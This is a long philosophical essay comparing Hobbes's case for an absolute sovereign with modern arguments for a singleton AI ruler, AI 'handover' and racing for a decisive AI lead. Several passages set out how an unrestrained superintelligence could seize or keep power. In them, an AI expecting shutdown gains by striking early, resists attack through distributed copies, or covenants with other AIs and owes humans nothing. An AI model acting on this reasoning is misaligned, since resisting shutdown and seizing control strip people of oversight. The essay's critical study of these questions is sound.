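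The condition is only half anarchic because states exist and mostly keep order. Bostrom finds one gap within states, where Hobbes thought the sovereign had solved the problem of disorder, and another between states, where Hobbes thought people could live with it. Some inventions would expose the first gap and others the second.

| Vulnerability | Bostrom's example | Source of the danger | Likeness to Hobbes |
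|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | A few people want mass destruction | The weakest can kill the strongest, and now a whole city |
| Type 2a | A nuclear first strike is safe for the attacker | Powerful states gain by attacking | Distrust leads moderates to strike first |
| Type 2b | Global warming is several times worse than it is | Huge numbers of people each do slight damage | Competition without fear |
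| Type 0 | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | Nobody knows about the risk | None |

The threat of punishment, which Hobbes relied on, fails against a Type 1 invention. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred by any punishment. In a world of 8 billion people, that is more than 8,000. The police would have to catch them beforehand, and a force that stopped 99.9% of 8,000 attempts would still let eight through. If each of the eight destroyed a city, the total might fall short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation, but if each could kill billions, a single one could exceed it.

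Changing people's motives would not help much. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of apocalyptic people would cut the Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a black-ball technology would need one such person or a million to cause disaster, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the number of people moves it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, which is a tenth of the range if the uncertainty covers three powers of ten and a twentieth if it covers six.

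Making people more altruistic has a similar weakness against Type 2b vulnerabilities. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a small part of their income but devastates civilisation if half the population takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% would tempt that many. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took a 2% saving to tempt half of them, this would prevent disaster only when the saving fell between the old threshold and the new one.

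A Type 0 disaster is an accident, so there is no conflict for a singleton to settle. American scientists expected their 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. A single ruler could make the same kind of error, but without rivals it would have time to study the risk first. Bostrom asks what the leaders of the wartime bomb project would have done if they had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten years of study to settle the matter. They would have wanted to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler would not.

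Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive black balls would require policing good enough to stop almost any individual and global governance strong enough to secure cooperation among states that have powerful reasons to cheat. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI software monitors the recordings and alerts human officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that the system would take less than 1% of world output if it cost about $140 per person each year. He also suggests milder measures against particular dangers, such as background checks for laboratory staff and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies.

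Bostrom treats global governance as a separate need because domestic surveillance does not stop a state that has its own reasons to strike first. A singleton AI could meet both needs, but so could a world state with enough cameras. In his "High-tech Panopticon," AI sorts the recordings while humans still make the decisions. The vulnerable world hypothesis therefore supports a very capable authority but does not show that the authority should be a machine.

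Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Hobbes had an easier case to make because his readers had lived through the war he wanted to end, whereas Bostrom's readers would be accepting intense surveillance to prevent a disaster that may never become possible. Bostrom answers that for some inventions, it would be too late to set up the surveillance system after the invention appeared. That is a good reason to prepare, but without an estimate of how likely such an invention is, it would justify almost any precaution.

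### Moloch and the Gardener

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) makes the step from a strong authority to a machine easier to see. It describes *multipolar traps*, in which competition for one thing rewards whoever sacrifices something else for it. Those who refuse fall behind, so in the end everyone makes the sacrifice and nobody has gained an advantage. Alexander names the process after Moloch, the god of child sacrifice in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*.

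One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. Waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so the waste from all 1,000 wipes out their profits. A filter that costs $300 a month would solve the problem, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. But a farmer who turns off the filter saves $300 and loses only $1, which leaves $999. Every other farmer has the same incentive, and if they all turn off their filters, their profits fall back to zero.

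An ordinary government could make the filters compulsory, but Alexander points out that governments have competitors too. He considers an authoritarian state that protects its people's values by force, and concludes that foreign societies without such scruples would probably outcompete it. The same would be true of any larger authority with outside rivals, so only a ruler with nobody outside its rule would be safe from this competition. Hobbes argued for unlimited authority from a similar regress, in which each judge needs another above it.

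Alexander calls this ruler a Gardener, a superintelligence that pursues human values and is strong enough to keep every competitor from overtaking it. He was reading Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* when he wrote the essay, so he clearly owes a debt to the singleton theorists. He admits that putting one mind in charge of everything risks another Stalin.

The regress works only if the most ruthless competitors always win, which is not the case. Britain banned children under nine from most textile mills in 1833 and remained the leading industrial power for decades, although some competitors had no such law. A society that protects its members may also get healthier workers and more loyal soldiers. Alexander himself gives four reasons why competition has not yet destroyed everything people value: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers, and coordination. He fears that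 technology will weaken these protections, for instance when firms no longer need human workers. The Gardener is therefore a response to a forecast about automation. The fish farmers are weak evidence that a Gardener is needed, because a local law would solve their problem.

### From an unseen enforcer to a god

Such a ruler could have a modest role. Bostrom describes a barely noticeable machine that enforces only a few background conditions, such as security. He warns against assuming that it would be rigid, unimaginative or eager to expand, as large human bureaucracies often are. It might encourage variety among its subjects if that served its goals.

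People might not notice this enforcer, but even if it acted only once in ten years, it would have to know what is happening in every kitchen and laboratory to stop anyone from building a Type 1 weapon. It also could not solve all four of Bostrom's problems while doing so little, because deciding which kinds of people may multiply is not background work, even if preventing wars and recording who owns which star system might be.

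Alexander has since described a range of more active rulers. In *Against Against Handover* (October 2026), he defends *handover*, the deliberate transfer of final control over society from humans to AI. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that Alexander distinguishes this from *successionism*, the belief that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at humanity's expense. Supporters of handover put human interests first and think aligned AIs in control may serve those interests best.

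Parekh places Alexander's five versions on a scale that begins with today's human control: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. (Kemalism is named after Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, and Claude is Anthropic's AI model.) Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, thinks Alexander favours the last. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, Alexander would let it choose its own direction and humanity's. He suggests giving it one instruction, "please arrange the world as you see fit". Another critic, Zhou (2026), singles out the same instruction in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*.

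Critics often have only this version in mind. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines handoverism as the belief that humanity should give ultimate control of its future to an all-powerful AI. Someone could reject that and still want AIs to make many important decisions. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), for example, argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* for giving AIs most high-stakes decisions once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. The AIs' values would change as they kept reflecting, so people would be accepting conclusions that nobody had yet reached.

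Alexander argues for handing power to AIs by treating government as a service they could automate. If people value a government for what it provides, and AIs come to provide it better than human officials do, then it is in people's interest to let the AIs govern. Hobbes, who judged a sovereign by the protection it gave, would have agreed with much of this.

The subjects of a singleton, however, cannot dismiss it as a customer can normally dismiss a bad supplier. Bostrom notes that the damage from a single bad state is limited because other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, and reformers can point to better societies elsewhere. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, so none of these limits would apply. The argument from service is therefore much stronger for automating a tax office, which people could hand back to human clerks, than for giving away the power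 to decide who runs the tax office.

The federalists' plans also ranged from narrow to broad powers, from Clark and Sohn's disarmament authority to the Chicago draft, which covered trade and migration. Bostrom's unseen enforcer would have powers near the narrow end. Alexander's God goes well beyond the Chicago draft, which listed the government's powers and provided for elections. Telling an AI to arrange the world as it sees fit is closer to Hobbes's covenant, in which subjects authorise everything their ruler will do. But Hobbes had each person make that promise to every other, while Alexander requires that "we" are satisfied with the AI, without specifying how many people that includes.

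Teslo finds the promised utopia closer to a dystopia, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also rejected handover. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) challenges such critics by arguing that every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligence at all, is either worse or too unstable to last. His argument has the same structure as Hobbes's comparison between a sovereign and war, and the exception matters as much here as it did in Hobbes's case. If governments could stop everyone from building superintelligence, nobody would need to choose between rule by one superintelligence and chaotic competition among many.

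### What a supreme ruler can do without being aligned

A ruler does not need good values to stop its subjects from fighting one another, because any ruler that wants to stay supreme has reason to confiscate their weapons and watch for plots. These measures would prevent wars between states and most Type 1 attacks, and perhaps the race into space, since distant colonies could become rivals. But they do not protect the subjects from the ruler, and the desire to stay supreme gives it no reason to share wealth fairly or to keep the musicians from dying out, so those results depend on the ruler's alignment.

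People who are unsure whether an AI is aligned can compare three outcomes. Let *G* be the value of life under an aligned ruler, *M* the value of life under a misaligned one, and *A* the value of going on without a single ruler. If *q* is the chance that the AI is aligned, accepting it is the better bet when

*qG* + (1 − *q*)*M* > *A*,

or, as long as *G* is greater than *M*, when *q* is greater than (*A* − *M*)/(*G* − *M*). Suppose, purely for illustration, that *G* is 100 and *M* is 0. If the present world is worth 60, people should want to be more than 60% sure. If they expect a black ball, and the present world is worth only 20, then 20% is enough.

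The vulnerable world hypothesis supports a machine ruler by lowering *A*, and with it the confidence that people need, but it provides no evidence about machines. Hobbes needed no confidence because he thought even a bad sovereign was better than war, which puts *M* above *A*. Somebody who thinks a misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone cannot argue this way. If *M* is far below zero, the required confidence rises, reaching 92% when *M* is −900 and the present world is still worth 20.

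A supreme ruler can ignore the limits of its job, and only its own values would make it respect them. People who want a machine ruler that only enforces disarmament therefore need to be nearly as sure of its alignment as people who want one that arranges the world.

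## How a single power could come into being

People who were sure that a supreme ruler would serve them well would still have to put it in power. Hobbes described two ways to do this. In *institution*, equals agree with one another to obey a third party. In *acquisition*, defeated people promise to obey a conqueror who spares them.

### Whether a forced promise binds

Some people considered a promise made to escape death void. Hobbes replies in *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical* that if they were right, nobody in any state would have a duty to obey, because people accept every sovereign out of fear. He gives his general rule, that promises made out of fear are binding, in Chapter XIV, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*. A prisoner of war freed on a promise of ransom must pay it, and a weak prince who accepts a bad peace from a strong one must keep it. Even someone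 who promises money to a thief owes it until the law cancels the debt.

In Hobbes's view, force alone creates no duty. A captive in chains owes nothing and may kill his captor to escape. The duty begins when the captive promises not to run away or fight, and the captor trusts him enough to leave him unchained.

Locke rejected this in the *Two Treatises*. He argued that a robber who forces a man at dagger point to sign away his estate gains no right to it, and that an unjust conqueror gains no right either. Rousseau wrote in *The Social Contract* (1762) that yielding to force is an act of necessity, not of will.

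In his reply, Hobbes treats all fear alike, regardless of who causes it. A merchant who hires guards and a merchant who pays off robbers both act from fear, but only the robbers create the danger they profit from. Hobbes has a better defence of forced promises when he argues that they save lives. If beaten people could never make a binding promise, the victor would have less reason to spare them. That is a good reason for them to keep the bargain, but it hardly shows that they have consented, as Hobbes claims, to everything the victor will do afterwards.

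Hobbes also doubted that existing states could pass a stricter test. Pomona College's *Commonwealth by acquisition* (2013), a set of seminar excerpts, includes a passage from the end of *Leviathan* in which he says there is scarcely a commonwealth whose beginnings "can in conscience be justified". He adds that if the right of English kings depended on the goodness of William the Conqueror's cause, perhaps nobody would owe a king obedience. Anyone who agrees with Locke about conquest therefore needs another basis for the authority of present-day states, such as the consent of the people now living in them. A world ruler who began as a conqueror might one day claim authority on the same basis.

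### The founding problem

Institution, in which people agree to create a sovereign, looks fairer, but Hobbes's own account of promises makes it hard to see how it could start. In Chapter XIV, he says that where there is no common power, whoever keeps an agreement first "does but betray himself to his enemy". If both sides still have to act, any reasonable suspicion makes the agreement void. The covenant that creates a sovereign is such an agreement. Everyone promises to disarm and obey, but the sovereign has no soldiers to enforce that promise until many people have already kept it.

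The philosopher Alan Ryan, whom Lippincott quotes, complained that Hobbes's argument, as Russell extended it to states, does not address how people could escape a war of all against all.

Hobbes considers what might make people keep their word in the meantime. Some take pride in keeping it, but he thinks they are too rare to rely on. An oath adds the fear of God, which he thinks is usually weaker than the fear of other people. He also says that a fear people already had when they made a promise doesn't excuse breaking it. Only a new sign of bad faith does, but a neighbour who is slow to disarm would soon give one.

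Acquisition avoids the problem because the conqueror already has an army when the defeated promise to obey, and he has done his part by sparing them. The two routes can also combine. A few neighbours who trust one another might pool their strength, and others might join for protection. Once the group was strong enough to enforce its rules, though, latecomers might join out of fear, much as they would submit to a conqueror.

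The Baruch Plan ran into this problem in 1946, when neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would go first. If the Americans had given up their bombs, they might have discovered too late that the Soviet Union was building its own. If the Soviet Union had admitted inspectors, they would have learned where its factories and bases were, and the Americans could have used that information to choose targets.

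Disarming in stages, as Clark and Sohn later proposed, limits what either side can lose at each step. But at some stage the enforcer has to become stronger than the strongest member, and that member has to allow this without knowing how the enforcer will behave.

A world authority might instead grow out of bodies that already exist. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power. It withholds help from those it thinks are building weapons, but can't use force against them. Assadi argues that such bodies would become a world government if they gained the power to enforce their decisions directly.

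Bostrom suggests that a catastrophe could speed up the formation of a single power, since the League of Nations and the United Nations each grew out of a world war. But even after both wars, the great powers kept their own armies and would not accept a United Nations without a veto, which suggests that a catastrophe may achieve little.

### Russell's ultimatum

Russell offered a way around the founding problem. The United States already had a weapon that no other country could match, so it could act as the enforcer until a world authority had its own forces. According to The Spectator (1947), he thought international controls might stop countries from making atomic bombs in peacetime, but that only a world government could stop them in wartime.

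His statements varied a good deal between 1945 and 1948:

| Date | Where | What Russell said |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 1945 | Private letter | An American war on Russia and a world empire could save the world, but he "should not dream of advocating" it |
| 20 October 1945 | Article in *Cavalcade* | If the Soviet Union still refused to join a confederation after time to reflect, war would be justified, and a pretext would be easy to find |
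| 3 December 1947 | Speech to the Royal Empire Society | A Western alliance should tell Russia to join or face war, and Russia would probably give in |
| 6 March 1948 | Article in *The New Leader* | The West should make the threat, but he had no opinion on whether it would work |
| May 1948 | Private letter to Walter Marseille | The Russians would probably not yield without war, and the war would be worth fighting |
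| November 1948 | Talk at Westminster School | The West should arm to deter Russia. If Russian aggression continued, war before Russia had the bomb would be better than war afterwards |

Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, found more than a dozen public statements that Russell made about Russia and war in these years, none of which called for an unconditional attack. Russell became less hopeful in 1948, after the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union's continued refusal to accept international control. The letter to Marseille is the only statement Perkins found in which Russell supported the threat while expecting it to lead to war.

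Perkins calls Russell's proposal a conditional form of preventive war. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, prefers "conditional threat of war" because Russell's aim was to prevent a war. He contrasts Russell with the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly asked why the United States should wait until tomorrow to bomb the Soviet Union if it could do so today. Perkins later replied that he didn't mind which label people used, as long as they understood that Russell wanted the West to fight if the Soviet Union refused.

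The condition gave Stalin a way to avoid war, but it did not make the proposal safe. Lippincott reports that Russell came to imagine a war that would kill about 500 million people and set European civilisation back five centuries, and still thought it worth fighting. On those figures, even a one-in-ten chance of refusal would mean an expected 50 million deaths.

An ultimatum might also have made the Soviets more likely to refuse. The American diplomat George Kennan warned in 1947 that threats could leave Soviet leaders unable to yield without losing prestige, and Blitz criticises Russell for never answering him. The American monopoly was also weaker than it looked, since the United States had only about a dozen atomic bombs in mid-1947.

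Russell's account of the episode changed over time. After press reports of the Westminster talk, he said, accurately, that he had not urged immediate war but had urged the democracies to be ready to use force. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". In 1954 Marseille published the 1948 letter, and Russell said he had forgotten writing it. When a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he answered that it was entirely true and that he did not repent of it. He explained that nobody can make a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

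In his autobiography, Russell wrote that he had given the advice casually, in one private letter and one speech, and had soon forgotten it, but his published articles and speeches show otherwise. His biographers Ronald Clark and Ray Monk suspected a cover-up, while Blitz blames confusion and exasperation after years of accusations. Blitz's explanation seems more likely, since Russell could hardly have hidden articles that anyone could look up in a library.

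### Turning a lead in AI into supremacy

Russell's plan depended on an advantage that lasted four years. Superintelligence might give someone a larger one, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. He says the holder could use it to stop everyone else from catching up.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he asks why the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to found a singleton, and why an AI with a similar lead might behave differently. He lists several things that restrain human organisations:

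- They seldom value twice as much power twice as highly, so they are reluctant to gamble what they have.
- They follow rules, including moral ones, that forbid some profitable acts.
- They are unsure what would happen if they tried.
- Their members have to cooperate, and may refuse.
- A takeover could cost them a great deal in lives, money and reputation.

A superintelligent AI might have none of these restraints. It could have goals that more resources would always help it achieve, foresee the results of its actions much better, and act without having to persuade generals or voters. If people controlled the AI, they would still have their scruples and disagreements, but the AI could make victory more certain and reduce the losses. According to Perkins, planners in Washington drew up secret plans for surprise nuclear attacks on the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. A president who expected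 such an attack to succeed without casualties would have found it harder to reject.

Assadi describes how faster economic growth could produce a decisive lead. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. A comparable acceleration could raise the share of a country that now has 15% to something like 95%. But wealth does not guarantee conquest. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output, yet its nuclear weapons and the artillery it has aimed at Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. Several countries might also speed up at about the same time, leaving none dominant.

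### The Manhattan Trap

The leader in an AI race has a weakness that the United States did not have in 1945, because its rivals can see the decisive technology coming. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues from two assumptions that supporters of an American race to superintelligence share. The first is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, which would require overcoming nuclear deterrence. The second is that states understand this and want to survive.

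If both assumptions are true, Katzke and Futerman argue, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. They consider three ways the United States might avoid this:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and the United States would have no need to.
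- It might keep the project secret. That would be hard, because rivals can observe construction and energy use, and Soviet spies penetrated even the original Manhattan Project.
- Its rivals might think they could win, but only in a race so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

Russell wanted the United States to act before the Soviet Union had the bomb, and a weaker state that is behind in AI has the same reason to act before the leader has superintelligence. But the United States did not attack while the Soviet Union built its bomb. A weaker state would have even more reason to hesitate, because the United States could retaliate. Katzke and Futerman make a good case that racing would create a serious danger of war, but not that it would make war likely.

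They then describe the race as a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival races, holding back yields 10(1 − *p*) on average and racing yields 2(1 − *p*) + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is below 8/9, or about 89%, so even imperfect inspection could give each side enough confidence to hold back.

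The result depends almost entirely on valuing winning alone at 2, only slightly more than a race between both. If a government thought winning alone was worth 9, the threshold would fall to 50%. If it thought winning alone was worth 12, it would race even against a rival it fully trusted, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman defend the low value by arguing that the winner might lose control of its AI, or that the few people in charge of the AI might overthrow their own democracy. Their game does not apply to a government that dismisses those dangers.

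Even a government that took the dangers seriously might race if it distrusted its rival. In another of their examples, the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders consider Chinese supremacy as bad as human extinction, they will build it, because 10% is the smaller risk.

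### Good intentions and a head start

Some people want the most careful developers to win the AI race. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, criticises a plan of this kind in *Contra Scott on SURA* (November 2026). The essay responds to Scott Alexander's argument against SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), a proposal for worried employees to leave the leading AI companies and warn governments and the press.

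Alexander wants to keep open another option, which he calls plan C. Companies that take alignment seriously would build as large a lead as they can, then pause just before AI becomes dangerously capable. They would use the lead to make one AI safe, and release it at the last moment before less careful companies caught up.

Buterin thinks plan C is equivalent to openly trying to dominate everyone else, despite its gentler tone. In both plans, people who consider themselves good build a dangerous technology first so that people they consider bad cannot. He uses Alexander's own earlier idea against him, that logical argument is an *asymmetric weapon* because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin classes plan C with violence, because if everyone who was sure of their own goodness followed it, they would all race. He says he holds his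 views with only medium confidence.

Alexander's defenders can reply that less careful companies are already racing and would not stop if one careful company withdrew. This is a strong point if the careful company really would use its lead for safety. But its rivals can see the lead much more easily than the intention behind it. Hobbes's moderates have the same problem, because a dominator would offer the same reassurances. A company that races ahead for everyone's benefit may therefore give others as much reason to hurry as one that wants to rule them.

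### Consent, war and the ruler's aims

A single power formed by agreement would have the strongest claim to consent, although the governments that signed might not represent their people. Russell's ultimatum would have let the Soviet Union choose only under threat, as a robber's victim does. A power with a decisive lead in AI might not need anyone's consent. Hobbes thought that conquered people owe obedience because they promise it, not because they have lost. By his reasoning, even a completely victorious power that never asked for that promise would still be in the state of nature with everyone else.

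Negotiating a treaty need not provoke a war, but talks can fail for decades while the parties keep arming. With an ultimatum, most of the danger falls in the weeks when the weaker side must answer. In an AI race, the danger could last throughout development, because each sign of progress could give rivals a new reason to attack. Bostrom points out that trying to prevent a singleton can also be dangerous.

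The routes also differ in who decides the ruler's powers and aims. Parties to a treaty can bargain over the ruler's powers, while a country that issues an ultimatum can largely dictate them. In an AI race, a few developers or officials might choose the ruler's aims before anyone else knew there was a choice to make. If they failed to align the AI, it would have aims that nobody chose.

Katzke and Futerman mention proposals for a single international project to build superintelligence, which would let several governments decide its aims together. Each government would have to trust the others not to build a rival AI in secret, so they would face the founding problem again. They might also have only one chance to get the aims right, since Bostrom thinks surveillance and other security technologies could make a singleton permanently stable. In England, by contrast, the descendants of the people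 William conquered eventually gained a parliament and the vote.

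## Where a machine ruler differs from Hobbes's sovereign

English kings summoned parliaments largely because they needed money. They also needed soldiers, and each king eventually died, so their subjects had regular chances to bargain. A superintelligent ruler might never need to bargain with anyone.

Hobbes relied on several facts about rulers that he hardly had to defend, because every ruler he knew of was human. Five of these facts would probably change if the ruler were a superintelligence.

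| What Hobbes could assume | What might change | Effect on the case for submitting |
|---|---|---|
| Equality: anyone can kill anyone | Humans could not threaten the ruler | Better enforcement, but the ruler has nothing to fear from its subjects |
| Dependence: the ruler's strength comes from the subjects | The ruler could run its own factories and forces | More stable rule, but no selfish reason to treat people well |
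| Consent: people authorise a ruler whose motives they share | They might not understand its motives or its reasoning | Weaker |
| Mortality: rulers die and states fall | The ruler might last indefinitely | No wars of succession, but no natural end to bad rule |
| Character: people take a ruler as they find him | Developers could choose its aims | Much stronger, if anyone can check the aims |

### Subjects who cannot fight back

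The secret plots and alliances that make people equal in Hobbes's account would probably fail against a superintelligence. It might read every message, and it need not have a single body to attack. Suppose that rebels have a 90% chance of destroying any one data centre, and that each attack succeeds or fails independently. If the ruler has copies in 20 data centres, the rebels have about a 12% chance of destroying them all. With 50 copies, they have about a 0.5% chance. But the copies might share a software flaw, in which case one successful attack could disable them all.

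This inequality doesn't by itself defeat Hobbes's argument, which requires only that the people who make the covenant are roughly equal to one another. The sovereign is not a party to the covenant and is meant to be far stronger than any subject. In a modern version, the roughly equal parties could be governments and AI companies. They can attack one another's data centres, none can be sure of winning, and they might all agree to obey a machine.

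AIs might also make a covenant among themselves. Copies of one model are closer to equal than any two people, and AIs with different aims could distrust one another for the reasons Hobbes gives. But humans would not be parties to that covenant, and for Hobbes, anyone outside a covenant remains in the condition of war. A sovereign set up by AIs could therefore keep peace among them and owe humans nothing.

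Hobbes's account of distrust would apply most directly to humans and an AI before the AI was secure. While people could still switch it off, and it could still disable them first, each would have reason to fear the other. An AI that expected to be switched off would gain by acting early, and people who suspected this would gain by switching it off sooner. Once the AI was secure, it would lose this reason to attack, but people could no longer stop it.

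Hobbes did consider a ruler whom nobody could resist. In Chapter XXXI of *Leviathan*, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, he explains that in the state of nature everyone has a right to rule everyone else. Nobody is strong enough to use that right, so people give it up for their own safety. A man of "power irresistible" would have had no reason to give it up, and could have ruled the rest as he saw fit without any covenant. Hobbes derives God's authority from omnipotence in the same way. He says it includes the right to afflict people who have done nothing wrong, as God afflicted Job.

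By this reasoning, a superintelligence that nobody could resist would have a right to rule even if nobody had promised to obey it. But this right means only that it does no injustice by ruling. Hobbes also says in Chapter XXI that every obligation comes from some act of the person who has it, so people who had promised nothing might have no duty to obey. Chapter XXXI also gives no one a reason to build such a ruler, because God's subjects have no choice about God's power, whereas people who have not yet built a superintelligence can still decide not to.

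### A ruler that needs nobody

A king has little strength of his own. In the Introduction to *Leviathan*, Hobbes describes the state as an "artificial man" whose strength is the wealth of its members. The king has an interest in his subjects' prosperity because he grows weaker when they do.

Suppose that subjects produce goods worth 1,000 a year, and that a cruel or careless policy cuts this to 200.

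| Source of the ruler's income | Income before | Income after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10% tax | 100 | 20 | 80% |
| A 10% tax, plus automated factories that produce 10,000 | 10,100 | 10,020 | 0.8% |
| Automated factories alone | 10,000 | 10,000 | None |

The first ruler has a strong selfish reason to avoid the policy, the second has hardly any, and the third has none. The third might even gain from ruining its subjects. If its machines could produce 600 on the land the subjects farm, it would be better off evicting them. Even a ruler that collected the tax would lose only 100 in tax and gain 600.

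Independence could also remove a reason for harsh rule. In Chapter XVIII, Hobbes says that governments impose their heaviest burdens because they need to prepare for war and their subjects are unwilling to pay for their own defence, not because rulers enjoy weakening their subjects. A machine with its own factories and no foreign enemies would not need to tax or conscript anyone. Its subjects might therefore be freer than a king's, as long as it wanted nothing else they had.

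States that rely on oil revenue offer a partial comparison, since their governments can collect money without taxing much of the population. Most people in Equatorial Guinea remained poor after companies found large oil fields off its coast in the 1990s, while the ruling family became very rich. Norway has put much of its oil money into a public fund. It was already a democracy when it found oil, so its politicians still needed votes even when they needed taxes less, whereas a superintelligence could rule without either votes or taxes.

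Human rulers depend on other people's obedience. Nicolae Ceaușescu, the dictator of Romania, fled his capital in December 1989 after the army stopped defending him. Jean Hampton thought every sovereign depended on people in this way, but a ruler with an army of machines would not. It would have the unconditional power that Hobbes wanted for his sovereign but that human soldiers could not guarantee. However, the soldiers' freedom to refuse orders was one of the few protections that the sovereign's subjects had.

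An AI would take time to become independent, because it would need chip factories and power stations, which people now build and repair. People could try to keep it dependent by refusing to automate that work. Hobbes would then say that the machine was not sovereign. The real rulers would be the people who controlled the power stations, like the ephors in Sparta, and they would have no superior to settle their disputes. Keeping the machine dependent may be sensible, but it gives up the single supreme power that the argument was meant to justify.

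### Consent without understanding

Hobbes's subjects do not have to understand their ruler's reasoning. In Chapter XVII they submit "their judgements to his judgement", and the covenant would achieve little if they kept deciding every question for themselves. People also consent to operations without knowing what the surgeon will do at each step. If such consent is enough, people could authorise a machine that nobody understands.

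A patient choosing a surgeon can look up how the surgeon's earlier patients fared and ask another surgeon for an opinion. A supreme ruler has no record in that role until after people have put it in power. They could study how the same AI had run a tax office or a hospital. That would be useful evidence, but an AI that people can dismiss has a reason to behave well that it would lose on becoming sovereign.

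Hobbes also thought that people could understand a ruler by examining themselves. In the Introduction to Leviathan, he advises "Read thyself". People want and fear different things, he says, but desire, hope and fear are alike in everyone, so a person who notices what they do when afraid can work out how others will act when afraid. Judging people's actions without this comparison is like trying "to decipher without a key". A subject who had never met the king could still expect him to fear death, enjoy praise and favour his children. A superintelligence might have no feelings like these.

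In Chapter II, Hobbes warns against extending this method to things that are not human. People grow tired when they move, he says, so they imagine that moving objects also grow tired and seek rest. People can easily make the same mistake about language models, because developers train them on human writing and their answers often express familiar hopes and worries. A novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone, so a convincing expression of a motive is weak evidence that the motive exists.

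Hobbes admitted that people hide what they want, and that only God can read the human heart. An AI ruler would differ from a human sovereign in this respect, because researchers can inspect the inside of an AI. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes "white-box" methods that examine a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while working on an answer. If these methods became reliable, people might understand a machine's motives better than they have ever understood a king's. But Lindsey, who works on them at Anthropic, writes that they still need improvement.

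People would also have to agree to be ruled by AI. In November 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that industry leaders were arguing over whether humans should willingly step aside. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Mills had found some people inside Anthropic who thought sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over decisions. Dario Amodei answered the same day that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He added that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security", which is almost exactly the sacrifice Hobbes recommended.

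The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) reports that two of Amodei's rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta, also objected to the idea, warning against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control". Williams does not believe Amodei's denial, and thinks Amodei's earlier writing and statements by other Anthropic leaders suggest otherwise.

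Williams calls handover extremely unpopular with the general public but cites Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of people who work on AI safety support it. Teslo thinks support is even higher inside the AI companies. Her estimate doesn't come from a survey and may be well off. If it is roughly right, the people best able to hand over power are much more likely to support doing so than the people whose consent they would need.

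A poll on this question would have to specify how much power people would be giving up. Someone might welcome an AI that advises ministers but reject one that replaces them. A vague question about AI in government could exaggerate support, as Gallup's question about world government may have done in 1946.

Hobbes held that a majority vote for a sovereign binds those who voted against it. Applying this rule to a machine would be a problem even if the majority were clear. If all 8 billion people in the world voted and 60% favoured the machine, 3.2 billion would have to submit to a ruler they had rejected.

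### The mortal god

Hobbes called the state a "mortal god", which foreign or civil war can destroy. Monarchs also die of old age. In Chapter XIX, Hobbes writes that people governed by one man would return to war at his death unless they had arranged for a successor. He calls the right of succession an "artificial eternity of life", and admits that it causes the most difficulty in a monarchy. When Charles II of Spain died childless in 1700, the dispute over his throne led to more than a decade of war in Europe.

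A machine ruler could avoid the problem of succession. It could replace worn-out parts and keep copies of itself, so it would leave no rival heirs and power would never pass to a child. For a reader who shares Hobbes's fear of civil war, this is an advantage over every human monarchy.

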